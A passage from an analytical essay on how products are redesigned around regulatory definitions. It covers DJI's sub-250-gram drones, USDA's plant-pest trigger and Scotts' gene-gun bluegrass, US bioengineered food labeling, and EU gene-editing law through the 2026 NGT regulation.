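Other members thought 250 grams too low because it would make people register things most of them regarded as toys, and owners might then ignore the whole system. They noted that other countries had chosen or were considering limits of 1 or 2 kilograms. Some cited 25 years of bird-strike records, in which birds averaging four pounds had very rarely caused fatal crashes. Still other members wanted no exemption at any weight. Manned-aviation groups complained that nobody had data on what a drone would do to an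 engine or a propeller, which was why the calculation left out collisions with aircraft.

This record is weak evidence that the industry wrote its own rule. Makers and sellers had many of the seats, yet the limit was far below what some members wanted. The Chinese company DJI, the world's leading maker of consumer drones, publicly praised the process (DroneLife, 2015). Two years later it published a white paper arguing that drones of up to 2.2 kilograms should count as lowest-risk, a limit that would have included its popular Phantom and Mavic models.

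All the members agreed that the 250-gram figure was for registration only, and that the FAA should not use it to set operating restrictions unless safety required it. But according to DJI, many other countries soon adopted the figure as a threshold for rules beyond registration, such as who may fly over people.

### A drone that weighs 249 grams

DJI stopped arguing against the 250-gram limit and designed a drone to fit under it. "We took that as a challenge," the company wrote of the limit. In October 2019 it released the Mavic Mini, a folding camera drone weighing 249 grams. Its launch announcement, *Take To The Skies With Mavic Mini* (2019), advertised that this weight exempted the drone from many regulations on heavier ones. The FAA states its limit as 0.55 pounds, or 249.5 grams, so the Mavic Mini was under it by half a gram. The limit includes everything on board, so adding propeller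 guards to protect bystanders would put the drone over it.

Japan's rules at the time covered drones of 200 grams or more, and DJI made a 199-gram version of the Mavic Mini for that market. A company representative confirmed to the South China Morning Post that DJI had designed it to fit the regulations (*Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*). DJI reduced the weight by using a smaller battery, which cut the flight time from 30 minutes to 18. The Drone Girl (2019), a drone news site, took the Japanese version as a sign that safety was not DJI's only reason for making the 249-gram model.

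This is a fairly benign form of avoidance by redesign. DJI's lighter drones do less damage when they fall on somebody, whereas adding unused pedals to a moped leaves it just as dangerous. If injuries from falling drones were the only harm, the threshold would have worked, because it led the largest manufacturer to make a safer product.

But registration was also meant to let officials trace a drone to its owner after an incident, and weight matters much less for that. In 2015 some task force members considered drones just over 250 grams to be toys, and a toy is unlikely to end up near an airport. DJI's Mavic Mini had a stabilised camera and could fly for half an hour, which contradicted the assumption behind the threshold that light drones could not do much.

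An American who flies a Mavic Mini for fun doesn't have to register it, as DroneDJ's *DJI Mavic Mini* notes. She is also exempt from the FAA's 2021 remote identification rule, which makes drones broadcast their identity and position, because it applies only to drones that need registration. She still has to pass the safety test, keep the drone in sight and get authorization for controlled airspace, and the FAA can still penalise her for reckless flying, as it did Pirker. The older test of purpose still applies alongside the weight threshold, so for paid work, such as selling photographs of a neighbour's roof, she must register a drone of any weight and hold a pilot certificate.

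### Japan and Britain move the line to 100 grams

Japan lowered its limit from 200 grams to 100 on June 20, 2022, when registration became compulsory, less than three years after the Mavic Mini's release. The transport ministry's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (2022) explains that some drones under 200 grams had improved enough to fly stably outdoors, and that the authorities often could not identify the owner of a drone flown inappropriately. The handbook does not name DJI, but its description fits the company's 199-gram model, which had sold very well in Japan. DroneXL (2020) had called the plan bad news for DJI.

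The ministry could change the weight limit quickly because the limit was in its own ordinance. Parliament had passed the registration requirement in 2020 but did not have to vote on the weight. This is how delegated updates are meant to work. The American limit is also in an agency rule, so the FAA could lower it without an act of Congress. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau now classes anything under 100 grams as a "model aircraft" rather than an "unmanned aircraft", so in Japan, unlike in the Pirker case, a model falls outside the definition. However, the label depends on the aircraft's weight, not on what the manufacturer calls it.

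British law excused "toy" drones, a category based on purpose, from registration and from the test of pilots' knowledge, but both owners and police found it hard to tell which drones counted as toys. Partly for this reason, the Civil Aviation Authority recommended replacing the toy exclusion with one for drones under 100 grams in its *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025).

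Most respondents to the authority's consultation opposed the change. About 75% of the answers on dropping the toy exclusion were negative, and 70% of respondents with a view opposed extending the pilots' test to drones under 250 grams. Model flyers sent in 77% of the online responses, so these figures mostly show what hobbyists thought. The opposition did not stop the change, but it may have softened it. The authority had originally proposed extending the test to all drones under 250 grams. It had also asked about exempting the lightest, with a cut-off between 50 and 100 grams, and it eventually chose 100.

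Since January 1, 2026, a person has needed a "Flyer ID", which involves a free online test, to fly a drone of 100 grams or more. The limit had been 250 grams. The authority estimated in *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* that the change could affect up to 500,000 people.

| Rule | Limit | 249 g drone | 199 g drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US registration, recreational flying | Over 0.55 lb (about 250 g) | Exempt | Exempt |
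| Japan, before June 2022 | 200 g or more | Covered | Exempt |
| Japan, from June 2022 | 100 g or more | Covered | Covered |
| UK Flyer ID, before 2026 | 250 g or more | Exempt | Exempt |
| UK Flyer ID, from 2026 | 100 g or more | Covered | Covered |

A manufacturer could respond with a 99-gram drone, but each further gram is harder to remove. Cutting 50 grams from the Mavic Mini for the Japanese market had already reduced its flight time by two-fifths.

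British registration rules depend on whether a drone has a camera as well as on its weight. Under the *Drone and Model Aircraft Code*, the owner of a drone between 100 and 250 grams must register for an "Operator ID" only if it has a camera. A camera adds almost nothing to the harm a falling drone can do, but people who object to a drone over their garden usually care more about the camera than the weight.

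## Genetically modified crops and food in United States law

Since 1987, apart from about four years, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA)'s rules for genetically engineered crops, meaning crops whose DNA a developer has altered in the laboratory, have mostly depended on whether the developer used material from a "plant pest". This is a rougher guide to the harm a crop can do than weight is for a drone. Food labels follow a separate definition, based on what the food contains when it reaches the shop.

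### The Coordinated Framework

In 1984 the Reagan administration set up a working group to consider whether genetic engineering needed new laws. The group decided that it mostly did not. Its policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), divided regulation among agencies under statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and many microbes, and USDA for plants.

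The administration argued that existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones and give companies more certainty. It also doubted that a single statute could suit products regulated by so many agencies. The working group wanted rules that would protect health and the environment without "impeding the growth of an infant industry".

The administration plainly wanted to help biotechnology companies, but that doesn't show that any company wrote the policy. According to the framework, comments on a 1984 draft improved its requirements. Anyone could comment, so this is weak evidence that firms such as Monsanto, later a leading seller of engineered seed, shaped the requirements.

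The White House invited comments on the definitions of "intergeneric organism" (one combining genetic material from dissimilar sources) and "pathogen" because they would determine which review each organism received. Three years later, the lawyer Edward Lee Rogers questioned whether either term was a practical basis for deciding this. His panel, which also included the president of the Industrial Biotechnology Association, is recorded in Rogers, Glass and colleagues' *Enforcement of Regulations* (1989).

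### The plant-pest trigger

USDA had no statute on genetic engineering, but the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957 let it control organisms that injure plants. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) used that authority to write Part 340, a set of rules for engineered organisms.

Under Part 340, an engineered plant is a "regulated article" if a plant pest supplied the new DNA, received it or carried it in, or if APHIS has reason to believe the finished plant is a pest. Before growing a regulated article outdoors or moving it between states, a developer must get a permit or, for some plants, file a simpler notification. To be exempt from these requirements, the developer must petition APHIS and show that the plant poses no plant-pest risk.

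In 1987 this definition covered nearly every engineered crop, because developers usually moved genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. The bacterium is a pest, so the crop counted as a potential pest too, even if nobody thought it would injure other plants.

The trigger therefore defined regulated products by the method used to make them, although the Coordinated Framework's central principle was that agencies should regulate products by their characteristics and risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains. The trigger covered genetic engineering broadly only as long as developers kept using plant pests.

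### Scotts' bluegrass

The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro developed a Kentucky bluegrass, a common lawn grass, that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. *In major shift, USDA clears way for GM bluegrass* (Voosen, 2011) reports that the company took the genetic material from corn, rice and *Arabidopsis*, a small plant often used in research. The company inserted the DNA with a gene gun, which fires tiny DNA-coated particles into plant cells, so it didn't need a bacterium to carry the DNA.

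In September 2010 Scotts asked APHIS to confirm that the grass was outside Part 340. The agency agreed in July 2011 and announced its answer in *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011). In its reply, which the campaign group Beyond Pesticides quotes, APHIS reasoned that Scotts had used no plant pests, so the agency had no reason to believe the grass was a plant pest.

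The bluegrass fits the pattern of avoiding regulation by redesign. If Scotts had used *Agrobacterium* to insert the same genes, the grass would have tolerated the same weedkiller, but the company would have needed APHIS's authorization to plant it outdoors. The gene gun was a common laboratory tool, so its use doesn't prove that Scotts was trying to escape the rule. But Scotts clearly understood the advantage, since in its letter it described its methods in detail and argued that they met none of the criteria for regulation.

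APHIS could also have restricted the bluegrass as a "noxious weed", a term Congress had defined broadly in 2000 to include plants that harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment. Two campaign groups had raised this possibility. But APHIS lists weeds by botanical group, and its rules treat engineered and ordinary members of a group alike, so it would have had to restrict ordinary Kentucky bluegrass along with Scotts' grass. It declined to list either. Mellon, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that a plant with no potential to become a pest could now "escape regulation entirely", as The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass* recorded.

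Scotts' senior vice president cited the earlier bluegrass decision when he told APHIS about planned field trials of two more grasses, in Shank (2012), *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality St. Augustinegrass*, and Shank (2013), *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality Tall Fescue*. APHIS also cleared a second Kentucky bluegrass, and its deputy administrator, Gregoire, added that EPA and FDA rules might still apply.

Requests like these became known as the "Am I Regulated?" process. It proved useful to developers using CRISPR, which changes DNA at chosen places and can produce a plant with no pest DNA. The industry escaped much of the rule without any change to its text. Most CRISPR crops fall outside Part 340, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations*, but their developers still ask for letters because official confirmation reassures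 trading partners and consumers.

### Three attempts at a new rule

APHIS knew that its trigger was becoming outdated. In 2004 it announced that it might extend Part 340 to engineered plants that could become noxious weeds, and the next year USDA's inspector general urged it to complete the change. APHIS proposed the extension in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015.

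In January 2017, APHIS made a second proposal. It would consider weed risk as well as pest risk, but add an exemption for plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods or by using chemicals or radiation to cause mutations. The agency withdrew the proposal after ten months, citing commenters' concerns that it would hinder innovation.

The final rule of May 2020, known as SECURE, kept the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could produce. It dropped the weed provision and a safeguard from 2017 that would have preserved some oversight of exempt plants. But it was broader than the 1987 rule in one respect, because it no longer depended on whether the developer had used a pest.

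| New plant | Review under the 1987 rule? | Review under the 2020 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Corn with a bacterial gene, made with *Agrobacterium* | Yes | Yes, unless APHIS had cleared the same combination of plant, trait and mechanism |
| Grass with corn and rice genes, made with a gene gun | No | Yes, with the same exception |
| Crop with a small CRISPR edit that breeding could produce, and no pest DNA | No | No |

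Scotts' original bluegrass remained exempt, because the 2020 rule excused every plant that APHIS had already cleared by letter.

As the last row suggests, developers could often avoid regulation even before the breeding exemption. The exemption was still valuable to them, for much the same reason that swap dealers had wanted their exclusion in a statute. It covered a whole class of plants, rather than the single plant covered by a letter, and developers could decide for themselves whether they qualified. Asking APHIS for written confirmation was optional.

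It is harder to establish who obtained the exemption. The American Seed Trade Association and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) later went to court to defend the 2020 rule, and the National Corn Growers Association welcomed it and hoped for further streamlining. These actions show that the groups supported the exemption, but not that they wrote it. The stated reason for withdrawing the 2017 proposal is better evidence that comments influenced the agency, though it does not identify the commenters as companies.

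The industry was also divided. The National Grain and Feed Association complained that the 2020 rule was too broad and could disrupt trade. Foreign buyers might reject edited crops, which is a problem for grain handlers if they cannot tell which shipments contain them. In March 2020, a group led by BIO had asked for a way to give the public more information about new products, but the final rule did not require developers to notify anyone. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, said most engineered and edited plants would now escape oversight.

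### The case for judging the product

The scientific argument for the exemption is that a change in a plant's DNA has the same effect no matter what caused it. Suppose a breeder irradiates thousands of seeds and finds one with a mutation that makes the plant resist a disease, and a laboratory then makes the same mutation with CRISPR. If the two plants are otherwise alike, they pose the same risk, and a rule that covers only the CRISPR plant adds costs without improving safety. The breeder's plant may even carry more unintended mutations, because radiation can alter other genes too.

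Expert reports broadly support this reasoning. A 1989 report by the National Research Council found that the risks of conventionally bred plants were "manageable by accepted standards". In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences study found that genetic engineering itself creates no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) adds that decades of APHIS reviews have not revealed a distinct set of risks from engineered plants.

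But the 2002 study also warned against assuming that every conventionally bred crop has acceptable risks. This is a problem for the exemption, because breeding can produce harmful plants, so an edited crop is not necessarily safe just because a breeder could have made it.

The study also called genetic engineering a useful and justifiable trigger for an initial review. This is compatible with its finding that engineering creates no new categories of risk, because a regulator can use the method to decide which plants to look at first, then judge each plant by its traits. The study's argument is stronger for plants with unfamiliar traits than for plants with exact copies of mutations found in crops that farmers have grown for years.

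### The December 2024 ruling

Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued over the 2020 rule, and federal judge James Donato vacated it on December 2, 2024. His *Order re Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) found two main faults in APHIS's reasoning. The agency had spent years explaining why its weed rules were inadequate for engineered plants, then declared in 2020 that the rules had "functioned well" without addressing its earlier concerns. It had also used the 1989 report to justify the breeding exemption while ignoring the 2002 study's warning.

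Donato wrote that APHIS might still be able to justify the exemption with an adequate explanation. He did not say that it was scientifically wrong or beyond the agency's powers. He upheld the agency's reasoning for another exemption, which covered new plants with the same combination of crop, trait and biological mechanism as plants APHIS had already reviewed. For that exemption, the agency had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained why 30 years of reviews had led it to disagree.

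Judge Donato struck down the whole rule partly because its defenders argued poorly for keeping some of it. APHIS did not explain how he could fix the weed problem while leaving the rest in place. The two trade associations predicted harm to farmers and developers but produced no evidence of it. Donato did not undo past exemptions, noting that APHIS had exempted at least 99 plants since 2020.

### The old definition in 2026

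The ruling restored the pre-2020 version of Part 340. APHIS reopened the "Am I Regulated?" process in January 2025 and the petition process that March, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. This was a mixed victory for the groups that sued, because the old definition excludes most CRISPR crops and new gene-gun plants like the bluegrass. The 2020 rule would have required developers to submit those gene-gun plants for review. The Breakthrough Institute found that APHIS had replied to developers faster since the old process returned.

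Developers of other crops still have to petition. APHIS announced a new corn petition on November 9 (Bergeson 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

USDA is again trying to narrow the rules. In June 2026, APHIS sent the White House an interim final rule for review. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026), the department had planned for the rule to exempt plants and microbes that EPA already regulates and products that USDA has previously reviewed and deregulated. Exempting products that have passed a review is easier to defend than exempting unexamined ones, but an EPA review might not cover the same risks as a USDA review.

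In May, USDA went further and requested comments on whether it should continue to distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all, and whether its general plant-pest rules could replace Part 340. If they did, developers would no longer need to avoid the definition of a regulated article, because engineered organisms would have no separate rules. In June, the European Union, which had long been stricter, adopted streamlined approvals for gene-edited plants (Davies, 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*).

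### When is food "bioengineered"?

Food labels follow a different definition. In 2016 Congress told USDA to create a national standard for disclosing "bioengineered" food. The statute applies the term to food that contains genetic material modified by laboratory DNA techniques, if the modification does not occur in nature and could not have come from conventional breeding. The definition therefore depends on both the method of modification and what the food contains.

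That second condition matters most for sugar and oil. Some sugar beets carry an added gene for herbicide tolerance. Factories purify the sugar from these beets, removing nearly everything else, including the DNA. A standard test may then find no modified DNA, and the sugar is the same substance as sugar from ordinary beets or cane. Highly refined soybean and corn oil may also contain no detectable modified DNA.

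The industry argued that foods such as sugar should be excluded from labeling because a "bioengineered" label would describe the crop, while the law refers to what the food contains. This is a good argument, because if two bags of sugar are chemically alike, the label gives no information about the sugar itself, and an inspector cannot verify the label by testing the sugar.

USDA's 2018 rule excluded food if its modified genetic material was undetectable. A manufacturer could qualify for this exclusion by using a refining process that tests had shown to make the material undetectable.

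| Food made from an engineered crop | Label under the 2018 rule? |
|---|---|
| Cornmeal with detectable modified DNA | Yes |
| Refined beet sugar with none detectable | No |
| Refined soybean oil with none detectable | No |

The exclusion probably removed a large amount of ordinary food from the requirement, because most American sugar beets, soybeans and corn are genetically engineered, and manufacturers use sugar and oil in many products. The tonnage of sugar and oil would be a poor measure of the exclusion's effect on labels, however, because a biscuit made with beet sugar might still need a label for another ingredient, even though a bag of the same sugar would not need one.

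In 2020 a group of retailers and consumer advocates sued over the rule, including natural and organic grocers with a commercial interest in labels on competitors' products. The district court largely upheld the rule, but on October 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit reversed the district court's decision on refined foods. The appeals court held that undetectable material is not "legally equivalent" to material the food does not contain, according to Daily Intake's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Bioengineered Food Labeling Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025).

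The court's distinction is sound. A laboratory may fail to find DNA because there is none, or because its test is not sensitive enough. Under USDA's approach, a better test could bring a food into the definition even if neither the law nor the food had changed. A manufacturer could also remove its product from the definition by refining it further, without changing the crop.

After the decision, however, USDA needs a way to decide whether sugar contains modified DNA when no test can find any. It could presume that food from an engineered crop contains modified DNA, and check purchase records instead of testing the food. That would be easier to enforce and would suit shoppers who object to how farmers grow the crop, but it would move the standard closer to a definition based on the food's origin. In *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025), the law firm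 Covington judged that the ruling could significantly increase the range of foods that need labels.

The ruling sent the invalid parts of the rule back to USDA for revision. According to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (November 2025), the existing rule was to remain in effect until the district court issued its orders and the department wrote new regulations, so labels did not change immediately.

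## Genetically modified organisms in European Union law

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as any organism, except a human being, with genetic material "altered in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or natural recombination. European law has never depended on whether a developer used a plant pest, so developers could not avoid it by switching from *Agrobacterium* to a gene gun. Before growing a GMO outdoors or selling it, a developer must assess its environmental risks and get official consent. Products that contain GMOs must be labelled, and the developer must monitor their effects after they go on sale.

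The directive supplements this definition with three lists of techniques:

- Techniques that produce GMOs, such as inserting DNA with a virus or injecting it directly. The list gives examples only, so a new technique can count without appearing on it.
- Techniques that do not count as genetic modification, such as in vitro fertilisation.
- Techniques that do produce GMOs, but whose products the directive exempts. The main one is mutagenesis, which means deliberately causing mutations.

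The exemption for mutagenesis is for an old practice. Breeders had been using radiation and chemicals for decades to cause mutations. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of GMOs, traces the idea of exempting techniques with a safety record to the European Commission's 1988 proposal for an earlier directive. The preamble to the 2001 directive gives the same reason, but the exemption itself lists "mutagenesis" without defining it. Its one condition is that the technique must not use recombinant nucleic acid molecules (roughly, DNA that a laboratory has joined in new combinations) or most GMOs.

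### How breeders read the carve-out

Wheat resists mildew, a fungal disease, when one of its genes stops working. Bread wheat carries six copies of that gene. A breeder could irradiate thousands of seeds, pick out plants with some of the copies broken, and cross them for several generations until all six are broken. Or she could use CRISPR to delete a few nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from all six copies at once. The directive exempted the irradiated wheat, but it was unclear whether it also exempted the edited wheat.

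The New Breeding Technologies (NBT) Platform, a coalition of seed companies, smaller firms and research institutes, argued in *The regulatory status of plants resulting from New Breeding Technologies* (2014) that "altered in a way that does not occur naturally" describes the result of the alteration. On this reading, a change that could have arisen in nature does not make a plant a GMO, even if a laboratory made the change. The edited wheat would then fall outside the definition, and the breeder would not need the exemption.

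If regulators disagreed, the coalition's second argument was that gene editing counts as mutagenesis, because dictionaries define mutagenesis as causing a mutation and gene editing causes mutations. It gave the example of the zinc finger nuclease, an older editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair the cut, sometimes with a few nucleotides missing. Radiation makes thousands of random changes, so the coalition presented editing as a more precise version of radiation mutagenesis, which the law already exempted.

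This is a good scientific argument, similar to the one American developers made for judging the plant instead of the method, but it is weaker as a reading of the directive. The coalition itself explained in its brief that the law exempted the listed techniques because of their long-standing use and safety record, and gene editing had neither in 2014.

### The Court's rulings of 2018 and 2023

The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) after Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, and other groups sued the French government over its exemption for mutagenesis. In January 2018 the Court's Advocate General gave a non-binding opinion that would have helped the breeders. According to Inf'OGM, the Advocate General saw no link between the exemption and the preamble's words about safety records.

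On July 25, 2018, the Court took the opposite view. According to its press release, the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-528/16* (2018) held that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only techniques with a history of conventional use and a long safety record. Bristows' *Are organisms that are the product of mutagenesis subject to the GMO*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the Court's reasoning that exempting techniques that appeared or mostly developed after 2001 would disregard the intention legislators had expressed in the preamble. The irradiated wheat therefore stayed exempt, while the edited wheat needed a full risk assessment and authorisation.

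The result surprised many lawyers. Sidley's *EU's Highest Court Rules on the Regulatory Framework* (2018) notes that it went against the Commission and all six governments that had intervened in the case. Many scientists were dismayed. Professor Jansson, who grew gene-edited cabbage, said, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (EU Law Analysis, 2018). Small farmers were delighted, and European Coordination Via Campesina's *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018) called the ruling a historic victory.

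The Court found that the legislators of 2001 had exempted only the methods they knew. That is a reasonable reading, because they had justified the exemption by experience with those methods. The Court did not find that edited plants were dangerous, and Jansson was right that nothing about the cabbage had changed. The ruling was hard to enforce, however. In 2023 the EU's network of GMO laboratories reported that no test can tell an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA, so an inspector with two bags of mildew-resistant wheat might have to rely on the breeders' records.

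In February 2023 the Court clarified the limits of the old exemption in another case from France, C-688/21. Breeders had long applied radiation and chemicals to whole plants or seeds, and later also to plant cells grown in a laboratory dish. The Court held that a technique does not lose the exemption merely because it is used on cells in a dish. A variant of an old technique loses the exemption only if its new features are likely to cause genetic changes of a different kind or at a different rate. The ruling protected many existing varieties and allowed some technical progress, but it did not help developers who used CRISPR.

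### The campaign for a new law

After 2018 the seed industry could no longer hope for a favourable reading of the existing law, so it needed new legislation. In November 2019 the Council, which represents national governments, asked the Commission to study the problem. The study, published in April 2021, concluded that GMO law was not fit for regulating plants made with some "new genomic techniques" (NGTs). In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate regulation for such plants.

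Some of the proposal's supporters had reasons other than profit from selling edited seed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, had recommended in 2020 and 2022 that regulators be more flexible about the data they require for edited plants. The laboratories' evidence on detection also supported reform. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organisations and cooperatives, later welcomed the law as a "landmark decision". They had expected it to give their members hardier crops.

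Opponents disputed the comparison with conventional breeding. In March 2023, before the proposal came out, the campaigning research institute Testbiotech wrote to the Commission about a discussion paper on possible criteria. Testbiotech's *Criteria for risk assessment of NGT plants* (2023) said the discussion paper had "a major misconception" in how it compared edited plants with those from older methods. Environmental groups wanted to keep safety checks for every edited plant. EU rules forbid GMOs in organic production, and organic farmers would have trouble keeping edited seed out if it were sold as ordinary seed.

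*Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us* (2024) applied the Commission's draft exemption to published data on edited plants in development or on their way to market, and found that 94% would be exempt from GMO law. The paper argued that some of these plants posed risks comparable to those of older GMOs. For example, plants that use RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, might harm insects other than the pests they target. The 94% figure does not measure safety, but it shows that the draft exemption would have become the normal route to market, with GMO law reserved for unusual cases.

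### The criteria for category 1

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025 on the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, which was adopted on June 17, 2026. The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from plants that the crop could crossbreed with, if necessary through advanced breeding techniques. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as bacteria, stay under the 2001 directive.

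The regulation divides NGT plants into two categories. Category 1 plants, which could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, are exempt from GMO law. This exemption closely resembles the American one that a judge vacated in 2024. All other NGT plants are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, with some adjustments.

For targeted mutagenesis, a category 1 plant must meet these limits:

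- Each substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides.
- Deletions can be of any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three changes. Changes in introns and regulatory sequences, which do not themselves code for protein, don't count toward this limit.
- The plant has no more than 20 changes per "monoploid genome", meaning one basic set of chromosomes.

In cisgenesis, a breeder can insert DNA of any length if it is a continuous sequence from the breeders' gene pool. The breeder can also replace existing DNA with such a sequence, or invert or move the plant's own sequences. These changes count toward the overall limit of 20 and must not interrupt one of the plant's genes unless the resulting combination of sequences already exists in the gene pool.

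The final text differs from the Commission's proposal, whose criteria *Genome-Editing Products Line up for the Market* reproduces:

| | 2023 proposal | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| New sequence inserted | Up to 20 nucleotides | Up to 20 nucleotides |
| Deletions | Any length | Any length |
| Changes in one protein-coding sequence | No separate limit | Three |
| Changes in the whole plant | 20 | 20 per monoploid genome |
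| Herbicide tolerance | Allowed | Excluded |
| Known insecticidal substance | Allowed | Excluded |

The new overall limit allows more changes in crops with many copies of their genome. The preamble ties the total to the number of copies, so bread wheat, which has six, could apparently have 120 changes. Plant-biotechnology associations had asked for the rules to accommodate such crops. AFBV's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2023), a marked-up copy of the proposal, changed the limit to 20 "different" modifications, which presumably would have let a breeder count the same edit in all six copies of a gene as one. The final law used another method, so the request is only weak evidence that the associations influenced it.

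### Herbicide tolerance and the purpose test

A plant cannot be in category 1 if its breeder intended it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Parliament asked for these exclusions, EUbusiness reports in *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*. They have little to do with whether a plant could have arisen naturally. According to the regulation's preamble, farmers who misuse herbicide-tolerant crops can end up with resistant weeds, or spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance remains outside GMO law.

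The exclusions address a plausible harm that counting changed nucleotides would miss, since changing just one can make a plant tolerate a herbicide. But they cover only traits that the genetic changes were "intended" to produce, so a company might claim that its wheat was meant to resist drought and that the herbicide tolerance was an accident. To make this harder, the law requires scientific evidence linking the changes to the intended traits, though officials still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

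### Verification, labels and patents

A breeder needs official confirmation that a plant is in category 1. If she wants to run a field trial in the EU, she applies to a national authority, which has 30 working days to check whether the plant meets the criteria. The Commission and other countries then have 20 days to object. If nobody does, the authority must decide within 10 more working days, so the process takes about 11 weeks. If anyone objects, the Commission decides after consulting EFSA. A breeder who has held no field trial in the EU applies to EFSA before selling the plant. EFSA has 30 working days to give its view, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision.

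These checks establish only whether the plant fits the definition and do not include a risk assessment. Once a plant has category 1 status, its conventionally bred descendants have it too. If a problem appears later, governments can still use the emergency powers in ordinary food and seed law.

Seed from category 1 plants must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and a public database will list the plants. This lets farmers avoid the seed, but the regulation doesn't require the label on flour or bread. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, though accidental or technically unavoidable traces won't break the organic rules. Countries can ban the cultivation of category 2 plants but not category 1 plants.

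The law also leaves companies free to patent edited plants. An applicant must list the relevant patents it knows of and state whether it is willing to license its own on fair terms. A licensing statement is optional for patents held by others. Nobody verifies this information. A company can argue that its wheat could have arisen naturally and still hold a patent on it, because European law bars patents only on plants that come exclusively from natural breeding processes such as crossing. Small breeders have reason to worry that a trait they obtained by crossing will look like someone else's patented edit. The Commission must assess that risk, among others, a year after the first NGT products reach the market.

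### The wheat under the old and new rules

The breeder's mildew-resistant wheat has six small deletions, one in each copy of the gene, so it is well within the limits. To make the edits, she may have temporarily inserted foreign DNA that produces the CRISPR tool. That DNA must be gone from the final plant. The table compares her wheat with some alternatives:

| Wheat | 2001 directive, after the 2018 ruling | 2026 regulation |
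|---|---|---|
| Six deletions, by radiation and crossing | Exempt | Not covered, still exempt |
| The same six deletions, by CRISPR | Full GMO rules | Category 1 |
| The same, plus 25 nucleotides not found in the gene pool | Full GMO rules | Category 2 |
| One edited nucleotide, for herbicide tolerance | Full GMO rules | Category 2 |
| A gene from a bacterium | Full GMO rules | Not covered, still under full GMO rules |

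Under the new EU rules, regulators judge a finished plant mostly by its DNA, but the method used to make it still determines whether they must check it. A breeder who uses radiation doesn't have to apply for anything or label her seed, even if her plant is genetically identical to one that regulators must check.

### Where the number 20 came from

The limit of 20 nucleotides predates the proposal. The NBT Platform used it in its 2014 brief to argue that a shorter piece of foreign DNA does not create a new combination of genetic material. The brief cited a 2011 report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and a group of experts from the member states, most of whom had concluded that a new combination requires at least 20 nucleotides.

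The Joint Research Centre's reasoning was statistical. DNA has four letters, so the number of possible sequences of 20 letters is:

4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

Bread wheat's genome has roughly 16 billion DNA letters. If they were in random order, a particular 10-letter sequence would appear about 15,000 times, so finding it in a plant would prove nothing. A particular 20-letter sequence would have only about a 1 in 70 chance of appearing, so if an inspector finds a known sequence of that length, it probably did not get there by chance.

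This calculation is a sensible way to decide how long a sequence must be to be recognisable as an insertion. It does not show what conventional breeding can produce, or what is safe. A change of one letter can disable a gene, while 30 extra letters in an unimportant stretch of DNA may do nothing. The calculation is also unrelated to the separate limit of 20 changes, which happens to use the same number. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* (2025) argues that this limit has no scientific justification, and that the location of a change in the genome matters at least as much as its size.

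### ANSES's criticism and EFSA's reply

The French food safety agency, ANSES, decided on its own initiative in November 2023 to examine the Commission's criteria. It finished its *Analyse scientifique de l'annexe I de la proposition de règlement* (2023) in just over three weeks because legislators were already debating the proposal. The agency's experts found several of the definitions unclear. They noted, for instance, that the draft definition of cisgenesis would cover DNA inserted at random with *Agrobacterium*, a method that the Joint Research Centre did not regard as a new technique. The final definition doesn't require targeted insertion either.

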